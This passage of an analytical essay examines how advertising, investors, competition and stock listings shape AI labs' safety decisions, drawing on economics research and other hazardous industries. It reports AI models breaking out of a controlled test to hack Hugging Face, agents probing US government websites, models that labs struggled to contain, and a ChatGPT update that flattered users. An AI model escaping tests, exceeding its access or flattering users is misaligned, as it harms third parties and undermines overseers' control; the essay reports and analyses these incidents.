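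The delay was short. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* announced ads for logged-in American adults on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go tier. The company promised that ads would not influence answers or appear near topics such as health or politics, and that it would not sell conversations to advertisers. It also said it did not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A target for daily users doesn't strictly contradict that, since a person can come back every day and leave quickly, but optimizing for either one rewards making ChatGPT a habit.

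OpenAI has a reasonable case for ads. Free users cost money to serve, and many of them couldn't afford a subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that ads help pay for the free and Go tiers, and that free users could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its own measures of consumer trust, but it took those measurements within weeks of the first ads.

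ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualized sales of $1 billion by the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a peak that may not last. The $2 billion rate is only about 5% of OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue. But The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August.

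The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI after two years as a researcher there, as the company began running ads. In a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* (2026), Hitzig wrote that advertising was not wrong in itself and that the first ads would probably follow OpenAI's principles. But Hitzig worried that a growing ad business would give the company ever stronger reasons to override those principles. Advertisers could make unusually powerful use of what people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs.

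OpenAI has built a useful barrier between ChatGPT's ads and its answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that uses the context of a conversation to find candidate ads, and a separate system that writes the reply. This makes it harder for an advertiser to buy a favorable answer. But OpenAI could still make the replies more habit-forming, which would sell more ads without any advertiser influencing an answer.

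### Who gets the computing power?

Serving customers and doing research both use computers, so a popular product could leave too little computing power for research. That does not seem to have happened so far. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, $5 billion of it on research and development. Anthropic also spends far more on computing for research than on serving customers. Neither company could have spent so much on research if investors had not expected sales to follow.

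The totals don't show which research gets the computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, which would study how to control AI much smarter than people. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend limiting the tasks that compete with an unmeasurable task when rewards can't protect it, and reserving a share of computing power does that. But Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never delivered the share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. The team's leaders left that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

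There was a similar dispute over research in general. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental work to improving ChatGPT, and that senior researchers had left as a result. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational research still used most of the company's computing power. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the same experiment can count as both foundational research and preparation for the next product. OpenAI could publish how much computing power it gives to safety work that no planned product needs, which would at least let outsiders see when it breaks a promise.

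### What happens to innovation when a company lists?

A company may list on the stock market just after a breakthrough that it was unlikely to repeat anyway, so comparing how inventive companies are before and after listing doesn't isolate the effect of listing.

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, got around this problem by comparing companies that filed to go public in the same year but faced different market conditions afterwards. Some companies withdraw after filing, often because the stock market falls while they are preparing to list. A two-month dip in the NASDAQ has little to do with how inventive a particular company will be in five years, so it keeps some companies private almost at random. As a check, Bernstein found that dips at other times, when they could not affect the decision to list, did not predict later innovation.

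Going public caused a 40% fall in how often other inventors cited a company's new patents, a common measure of their importance. The number of patents didn't change, which suggests that companies moved toward safer, more conventional projects. *Innovator's Dilemma* (Bernstein, 2017) reports that the sample behind these findings covered nearly 2,000 technology companies, and that inventors became about 18% more likely to leave. The quality of work by inventors who stayed fell by 48%.

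This resembles the multitask model, since shareholders can count patents and profits each quarter but can't easily judge a risky long-term project. Bernstein (2012), in *IPOs and Innovation*, found some evidence that managers were protecting their careers. But listed companies had the money to buy other people's inventions, and almost a third of their patents over the next five years came from acquisitions. The acquired patents were better than the ones they produced themselves. Bernstein warns against concluding that listings harm innovation overall, because the prospect of a listing encourages people to fund young companies, and inventors who leave often start new ones.

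Other evidence is more favorable to going public. Acharya and Xu found in *Financial Dependence and Innovation* that, in industries that need a lot of outside capital, listed companies produced more and better patents than similar private ones. Frontier AI needs more outside capital than almost any other industry. Carrier Management (2022) described a study of 207 consumer-goods companies in which about 70% of listings led to a slump in innovation, but companies that had committed to breakthrough products before going public avoided it.

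Anthropic had been listed for less than three weeks by early December 2026, so its record can't settle the matter yet. It also fits Bernstein's sample poorly, because its private investors already expected fast growth and labs keep many of their best ideas secret instead of patenting them. The finding about departures probably applies best to Anthropic, since its employees hold such valuable shares. Some could leave to do public-interest research that no company would fund. Others could found rival labs, and in most models of the AI race an extra lab increases the danger.

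A shift toward conventional projects would have mixed effects on safety. It might delay more capable AI by discouraging daring ideas about how to build it, but it could also discourage daring ideas about how to control it.

### Research that pays off late

Cancer drugs offer a way to measure how companies treat distant payoffs. A company usually has to show that a drug helps patients live longer, and that takes much longer when the patients would have lived for years anyway. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials. A private company funded a 3-year trial for advanced cancer, while the US government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial for cancer that had not spread.

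Across almost four decades of trials, Budish and colleagues counted more than 17,000 for cancers that had returned, about 6,000 for cancers that hadn't spread, and only about 500 for preventing cancer. That pattern alone proves little. Early cancers might be harder to treat with drugs, and even a government with no interest in profit should prefer a quick result to a slow one. They therefore made two further comparisons:

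- **Blood cancers.** Regulators let companies test many drugs for blood cancers by counting blood cells instead of waiting to see who survives. For these cancers, longer survival didn't reduce the number of trials, so the waiting time seems to be what puts researchers off elsewhere.
- **Public and private money.** When a group's five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer private ones. Of roughly 120 trials that lasted over 20 years and reported a sponsor, essentially all had public funding.

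Waiting deters public funders too, but it deters companies about 50% more. Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of this difference comes from impatient managers and how much from patents, which last 20 years from filing and may expire before a drug that is slow to develop reaches the market. AI labs depend less on patents, but a lab's lead over rivals lasts only months, so it has little hope of being the only one to profit from a discovery that becomes useful years later.

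Safety research also lacks the market that most cancer research has. A method for controlling an AI that doesn't exist yet has no buyers, and its benefits will go mainly to people who never pay the lab. The cancer evidence therefore probably understates the gap for this kind of work.

It also suggests a remedy. Companies developed cervical cancer vaccines after regulators agreed to judge them by whether they prevented infection with the virus that causes the cancer, instead of waiting decades to count cases. A trustworthy early measure of whether a safety method will work on stronger models could draw private money into research that now looks too slow. If the measure were unreliable, labs would, like the teachers, work hard to raise a score while neglecting whatever it leaves out.

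### Which business model causes which distortion?

Suppose each conversation with a chatbot costs a lab 5 cents. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and has 100 conversations earns the lab a $15 profit, but one who has 200 earns it only $10. If the lab shows ads worth 8 cents per conversation instead, its profit rises from $3 to $6 when use doubles from 100 to 200 conversations. If it charges a business 15 cents per conversation, its profit rises from $10 to $20.

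A lab that earns its money from subscriptions has a reason to answer people quickly without prolonging their sessions, as long as they renew. A lab that charges by use has a reason to make its model wordy, but its customers see the bill and can cut back. People using a chatbot with ads get no bill, and may not notice that they are spending longer on it than they intended.

| Source of income | What the lab has most reason to improve | What it may neglect |
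|---|---|---|
| Advertising | How often people come back and how long they stay | Honest answers that users dislike, and their time |
| Subscriptions | Whether people feel the service is worth renewing | Faults that users can't see, and flattery that they enjoy |
| Business contracts | Tasks that the customer can check, such as whether code runs | Hidden flaws, and harm to people outside the business |
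| Investors betting on AGI | Impressive demonstrations and rapid growth | Slow research, and everyday reliability |

Early OpenAI belonged in the last row. Merchant connects its lack of interest in revenue with years of near-zero interest rates, when investors would fund an ambitious vision without asking for a business plan. That gave its researchers a lot of freedom, but until OpenAI had a product, it had no customers to point out flaws.

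In February 2026, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* to keep ads out of its chatbot, arguing that ads would give the company a reason to prolong conversations. Avoiding ads removes the clearest incentive to do so, but others remain. Almost ten months before ChatGPT carried any ads, OpenAI released an update that made it flatter users. Most of those users paid nothing, and each extra conversation with them cost OpenAI money. They were still valuable because some would subscribe later and because investors pay more for a product with a growing audience.

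## Have labs changed safety decisions for commercial reasons?

The incentives described so far suggest that labs will sometimes shorten or skip safety work to save time or money. Nobody can observe what a lab would have decided without rivals or investors, so the best alternative is to look for signs of commercial pressure in what people said and did at the time, and to consider whether something else would explain the decision equally well.

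### A week's delay for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, Anthropic was days away from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was closing an investment round at a valuation of more than $60 billion. Senior members of its safety team warned Amodei that, without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help make biological weapons. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that staff offered to work through the night and finish the extra tests in 72 hours to keep the release on schedule, but Amodei told them they would do a bad job and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late.

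The result mattered because a policy Anthropic had adopted in 2023 required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make such a weapon. Until those protections were ready, Anthropic would have had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or not release it.

Commercial pressure is easy to see in this case. Staff proposed squeezing the tests into the release schedule, and Amodei called even the short delay "painful" because of the competition. He still chose to delay. But because the delay was short and the tests came out as Anthropic would have hoped, nobody knows what it would have done if the model had needed months of work. The account of the conversation also comes from Amodei himself.

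Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and narrowed them the same month. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the security standard no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders, or any employees working for a foreign state, from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of theft. That may well be right, but a company in a hurry would also want to relax a standard in the month it had to start meeting it.

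### Days of testing instead of months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough and was short of resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," a current tester said, as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

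OpenAI had another explanation. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's new safety rules. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the report, OpenAI wrote that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up, while still using experts for slower "deep dives". A few days of testing might be enough for a model that differs only slightly from the last one, whereas GPT-4 was a big step up from its predecessor.

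Faster tests don't fully resolve the complaint, because the Financial Times's sources said testing had become worse as well as shorter. Later that month, OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter people, even though some expert testers had doubts about it. OpenAI also chose the faster schedule while Google, Meta and xAI were all releasing competing models. This is probably the clearest case of competition reducing safety work at a frontier lab, although it depends on unnamed sources and doesn't show that longer tests would have found anything catastrophic.

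### Permission to respond to a careless rival

If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's new *Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to lower its own requirements for that type of risk. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

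The clause isn't proof of a commercial motive, because a nonprofit with no customers could justify it with the same reasoning. Suppose ten people want an AI model's help to make a weapon, and every lab's model refuses. Then a rival releases a model that helps all ten. OpenAI's refusals no longer stop anybody but still hinder honest biologists, so relaxing them would do little harm. If the rival's model is good enough to help only six of the ten, OpenAI's refusals still stop the other four.

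But the clause is triggered by what a competitor does, even if OpenAI's own model is as dangerous as before. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the overall risk would rise. A group of its safety leaders recommends what to do, and its executives, who have to worry about sales, make the final decision.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause immediately. A lab could keep its promise to be more careful than the rival while weakening its own safeguards considerably. If three labs have safeguards that score 9 out of 10 and a fourth releases a model with safeguards that score 3, all three could drop to 4 and still keep the promise. The condition about overall risk would be the only obstacle.

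### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy it had applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier versions had committed the company to stop developing and releasing models if it couldn't keep the risks acceptably low. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research group, compare the old and new rules in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

| | Before February 2026 | Afterwards |
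|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a more dangerous model | Pause, with an exception if a rival is passing the same threshold without equivalent safeguards | Publish the risks and the reasons for going ahead; delay only in certain situations |
| A model can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher | Make a case that the risks are acceptable | No special requirement until AI could double the pace of progress |
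| Protection against theft by foreign states | A commitment for later models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| ASL-3 protections already in place | Required | Still required |

Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped while competitors carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

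Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It said it could no longer tell clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company could not provide some of the safeguards alone. It cited the research organization RAND, which had described its own highest security standard as "currently not possible."

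A lab with no shareholders would face the same ambiguous tests and impossible standard. But in its argument about competitors, Anthropic comes close to admitting that competition changed a safety rule. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called that explanation an oversimplification that "doesn't seem wrong". Anthropic says it feared losing its influence on safety. It would also have lost customers, and because sales fund its safety research, the two motives are very hard to separate.

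Anthropic's argument is also open to question. In Gan's model, even a lab that slows down alone makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely. But the model assumes that all labs are equally careful, while Anthropic's argument depends on its rivals being much less careful than it is. Anthropic gave up the pledge as a precaution, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. Under the old rule, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it. The new rule weakens that incentive. Williams and Freund had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the exception for rivals, which the company had broadened in 2024, made a pause even less likely. On that view, the 2026 change made the company only slightly less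 safe, but the original promise was also weaker than many people had believed.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it is about to build a model that could transform research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. A lab whose lead lasts only months will rarely meet the first condition, and the second fails if even one of those competitors lacks strong safety measures.

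### OpenAI halts training twice

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI was caught unaware. On August 18, the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold.

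Besides the attack, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. Models at that level need safeguards while they are still in development, so OpenAI's own rules gave it a reason to slow down. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also rewriting those rules.

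OpenAI paused training while under commercial pressure, which suggests that such pressure does not always override safety. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("Slamming on the brakes, OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks"), noted that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth at the time. Its revenue had risen only 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic had earned more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI also accepted new, ongoing monitoring that it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

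If the two-week pause had delayed all of OpenAI's revenue growth by two weeks, a rough estimate is that the company would have lost around $600 million in a quarter. Its revenue grew by about half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, which is about 6% every two weeks. The true cost was probably much lower, because ChatGPT kept running and Altman said that only later releases would be affected. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, after adding safeguards that its framework required.

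On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Hours later, it said it had again paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. As before, customers could still use ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI again pauses frontier model training").

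Some people online suspected that the August pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. The simplest explanation is probably that OpenAI's models had attacked another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't want them to do it again. That is a safety motive but also a business one, since another attack could bring lawsuits, new laws and frightened customers. If this was market discipline, it came only after Hugging Face had been attacked.

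Anthropic, which had disclosed three intrusions during tests of its own models in July, moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, 北京商报 reported. These engineers, about 3% of its staff, would otherwise have been working on products to sell.

Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI weakened its safety work that summer. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, and described this as streamlining before a stock market listing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes OpenAI's reply that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders for each type of risk all reported to its head of safety. Both sides agree that different senior staff now handle different risks, such as biology and hacking. Putting the experts closer to the people who build the models could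 help, but splitting up the work may make it easier to miss a danger that falls between two areas.

### Why did OpenAI put off its listing?

Altman ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, saying that, given everything happening with safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) report in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that he wanted to do the safety work "as a private company". He also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, saying it allows decisions against shareholders' interests.

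The timing weakens this explanation. The New York Times reported in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was already leaning toward 2027. Ma recalls that a major consideration then was the listing of SpaceX, whose shares jumped at first and then fell quickly. Markets were also unsettled, with the war in Iran pushing up oil prices. OpenAI was losing far more money than Anthropic, and to go public it would have had to publish detailed accounts that would be compared with Anthropic's better ones.

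Safety may have been the final reason for a delay that OpenAI already wanted. Even if safety was the main reason, postponing a listing is different from giving up revenue. OpenAI could still raise money privately, and it avoided a share price that would react to every pause. Anthropic faced the same choice with stronger finances. Amodei called for slower AI development on the day Altman's interview appeared, and Anthropic listed its shares two months later.

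### Lower scores and unreleased models

Moonshot, a Chinese lab, quantified how much hacking ability it gave up for safety. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

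Moonshot had a good safety reason to do this during training. It publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run a copy, and Moonshot can't add safeguards to that copy or take it back. Moonshot probably lost little business by doing so. Few customers buy a general-purpose model to attack computers, although security companies use such skills to test their clients' defenses. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka wrote in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among models with public weights on an independent index. Moonshot also got credit for being responsible while selling a model that was far better at hacking than its last one.

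Labs more clearly give up sales when they hold back a whole model. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in math. But a lab can still use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, keep rivals from studying it and get publicity from its results. The model may also be too expensive to offer to millions of people. A lab that mainly wants to reach AGI first could therefore hold back its best model for competitive reasons.

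Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 is easier to interpret. The company had no product on the market, and ChatGPT then took the lead that Anthropic might have had. But Anthropic was young and its investors weren't yet expecting billions in sales, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would do today.

### What people inside the labs say

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, accusing both of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI act as people intend, publicly agreed about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence.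 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer.

Hubinger and Pachocki still worked for the companies they were describing, which makes it harder to dismiss them as disgruntled. Their statements are good evidence of the danger and the speed, but weaker evidence of the motive, because Coxon's complaint was about a race to superintelligence, which need not be about money. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told people to watch what the companies lobby for, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments didn't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

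In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but also that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point, since it happened during an internal test, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making that argument because it would like to sell the model.

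The day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling the lab "not a safe AI company." According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, along with some people who want AI to develop faster. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

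In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson answered criticism of this kind by saying that the company had sought a race to the top on safety and remained true to its vision. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its first employees came from the AI safety community, and it now has more than 5,000 employees. Hiring so quickly makes it harder for any organization to keep its original culture, and Anthropic did so because it had products to sell and investors' money to spend. Commercial success could therefore have weakened its caution even if no investor ever asked it to take a risk.

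### Which decisions become public?

The public cases are a biased sample of labs' decisions, because companies announce sacrifices that make them look responsible and unhappy employees leak decisions that make their employer look reckless. Tests that nobody ran and risky projects that managers quietly cancelled rarely become public.

Two hypothetical labs each face 50 choices between safety and speed. The first chooses safety 40 times and announces a quarter of those decisions, while employees leak half of the other 10. The public hears of 10 decisions for safety and 5 for speed. The second lab chooses safety only 20 times, but it announces half of those decisions, and its more loyal staff leak only a sixth of the other 30. The public hears the same totals, although the second lab chose speed three times as often.

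So counting the cases on each side would be a mistake. It would also make Anthropic and OpenAI look worse than labs that have fewer employees who speak out or that have promised less, since a lab can't be accused of abandoning a pledge to pause if it never made one.

Companies' own explanations should be read with similar care, because companies have cited safety for opposite decisions. OpenAI paused training for safety, and Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because it thought that pausing alone might make the world less safe. Both explanations could be sincere, but a safety argument is poor evidence of a lab's motive if the lab can always find one for what it does.

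Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek that "you can't really fight the market head-on", and Anthropic acknowledges in its new policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". These admissions are more convincing because they don't help those who made them. Together with the shorter tests at OpenAI, they make it very likely that commercial pressure has changed some safety decisions, but they don't show how often this happened or how much danger it added.

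Regular disclosure would give outsiders a better sample of labs' safety decisions, because a fixed schedule makes it harder to publish only the flattering ones. Anthropic now promises a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for continuing to develop and release them. But Anthropic assesses its own progress and decides what to remove from the public version, and Williams and Freund note that it has to bring in an outside reviewer only in narrow circumstances.

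## What do other hazardous industries show about profit and safety?

Outsiders hear about only a biased sample of AI labs' safety decisions. Older industries have better data, because American airlines, nuclear plants and factories have had to report accidents or injuries for decades. Economists have used those reports to test whether companies under more financial pressure do more harm, and the results vary a lot between industries.

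### When an unsafe plant loses money

Until the late 1990s, most American nuclear plants belonged to utilities, and state regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. Many states then deregulated, and about half of the plants went to companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these plants with the ones that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. The sold plants had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that operating performance also improved by 10%, mainly because the reactors spent less time out of service.

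Hausman's explanation is that an accident that closes a reactor costs its owner much more when the owner's income depends on selling electricity. Suppose a reactor earns $720,000 a day above its running costs, and a $5 million repair would remove a 50% chance of a 20-day shutdown. The shutdown would cost $14.4 million, so the repair saves $7.2 million on average, a net gain of $2.2 million for the owner. A utility that can pass four fifths of both the repair cost and the shutdown loss on to its customers gains only $440,000.

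The improvement in safety may be smaller than Hausman estimated. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and method. The estimated effect shrank, and it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if the true effect is zero, the plants produced more electricity without the decline in safety that people had feared. But competition may not be the only reason, because the sales also left three large companies owning a third of the country's nuclear capacity, and those companies may have been more experienced at running reactors.

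None of these figures measures the chance of a meltdown. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a disaster, and warns that the result depends on a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. The result might not apply to a plant that is about to close, because its owner has few future profits to protect.

### When customers can't judge what they are getting

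Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim for a high return within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened when such firms bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. The study covered 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, and measured deaths during the stay and the following 90 days.

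In a simple comparison with other homes, deaths rose by only about 2% after a purchase. But the new owners also admitted healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues relied on people's tendency to choose a home near where they live. Living close to a private-equity home has little to do with how ill someone is, so distance sorts patients between homes almost at random. With this method, they estimated that going to a private-equity home raised the chance of death by 11%. Their figures imply that about 15 in every 100 patients died within the period, so the increase would be one or two more deaths per 100 patients.

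Nursing assistants spent 3% fewer hours on each patient, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled. The government provides 75% of an average home's revenue, and the decline in quality came from homes that depended on Medicare more than average. Patients and families also find quality hard to judge, and earlier research found that they responded weakly, if at all, to published ratings. A home could therefore give worse care without losing much income.

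The study's main weakness is that private equity firms choose which nursing homes to buy. They preferred larger homes in cities, and Gupta and colleagues could only partly correct for that. All the homes compared were run for profit, so the study can show the effect of a stronger profit motive but not how a home with no profit motive would have done. Competition may still help when private equity owns the homes. Gupta and colleagues cite research by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private equity made nurses more available in competitive markets and less available where a few homes dominated.

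### When money is short or a target is close

Stock market analysts forecast listed companies' profits, and a company's share price can drop if its profits fall slightly short. Managers who expect to be close to the forecast therefore have a reason to raise profits a little. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found more injuries at American companies that met or just beat the forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. For a company with 10,000 workers, that is about 46 more injuries a year.

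*Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (MEC&F Expert Engineers, 2017) covers 868 companies from 2002 to 2011. The extra injuries went with heavier workloads and with cuts to the kind of spending that includes training and supervision. This is a correlation, though, and companies that land just above a forecast may be unusual in other ways. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, by Bradley, Mao and Zhang, however, found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed. The two findings could both be true if analysts notice a company's long-run safety record but can't see recent cuts to training.

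A company that is short of money may skip safety work even without a forecast to meet. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating profit rose by 7.6% of its revenue, its accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower, a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures for a typical airline in the 1980s. The pattern held when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, so it isn't just due to some airlines having better managers. But an average airline had only 1.35 accidents a year, which made the effect hard to measure precisely. The effect was strongest at smaller airlines and unclear at the largest, perhaps because regulators watched those more closely. Rose found no sign that accidents became more likely after the government deregulated airlines in 1978.

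A later study of 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007, described by Brigham Young University, found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its goal, and became less likely as profits moved away from the goal in either direction. This pattern fits Caskey and Ozel's findings on injuries better than it fits Rose's findings, since an airline that has badly missed its goal gains little from one more small cut.

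Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, looked at injuries across 2,251 American companies from 2002 to 2009. Workplaces whose parent company had substantially more debt relative to its assets (about 22 percentage points more) had 5.6% more injuries the following year. That could have other explanations, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed how much cash a company had for reasons unrelated to safety:

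- **A tax holiday.** In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave some of them a windfall.
- **The financial crisis.** Companies whose loans happened to come due in 2008 struggled to replace them.
- **Oil prices.** When oil became more expensive, oil companies had more cash to spend on their other businesses, such as factories that didn't produce oil.

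Injuries tended to fall when companies gained cash and rise when they lost it, especially at companies with a lot of debt. One test covered only 19 oil companies, and no single test is conclusive, but the tests used three unrelated events, which are unlikely to all mislead in the same direction.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that injuries became more common after companies broke the terms of a loan and their lenders pressed them to cut costs. This counts against the idea that lenders make a company more responsible, though they may well make it more careful with money.

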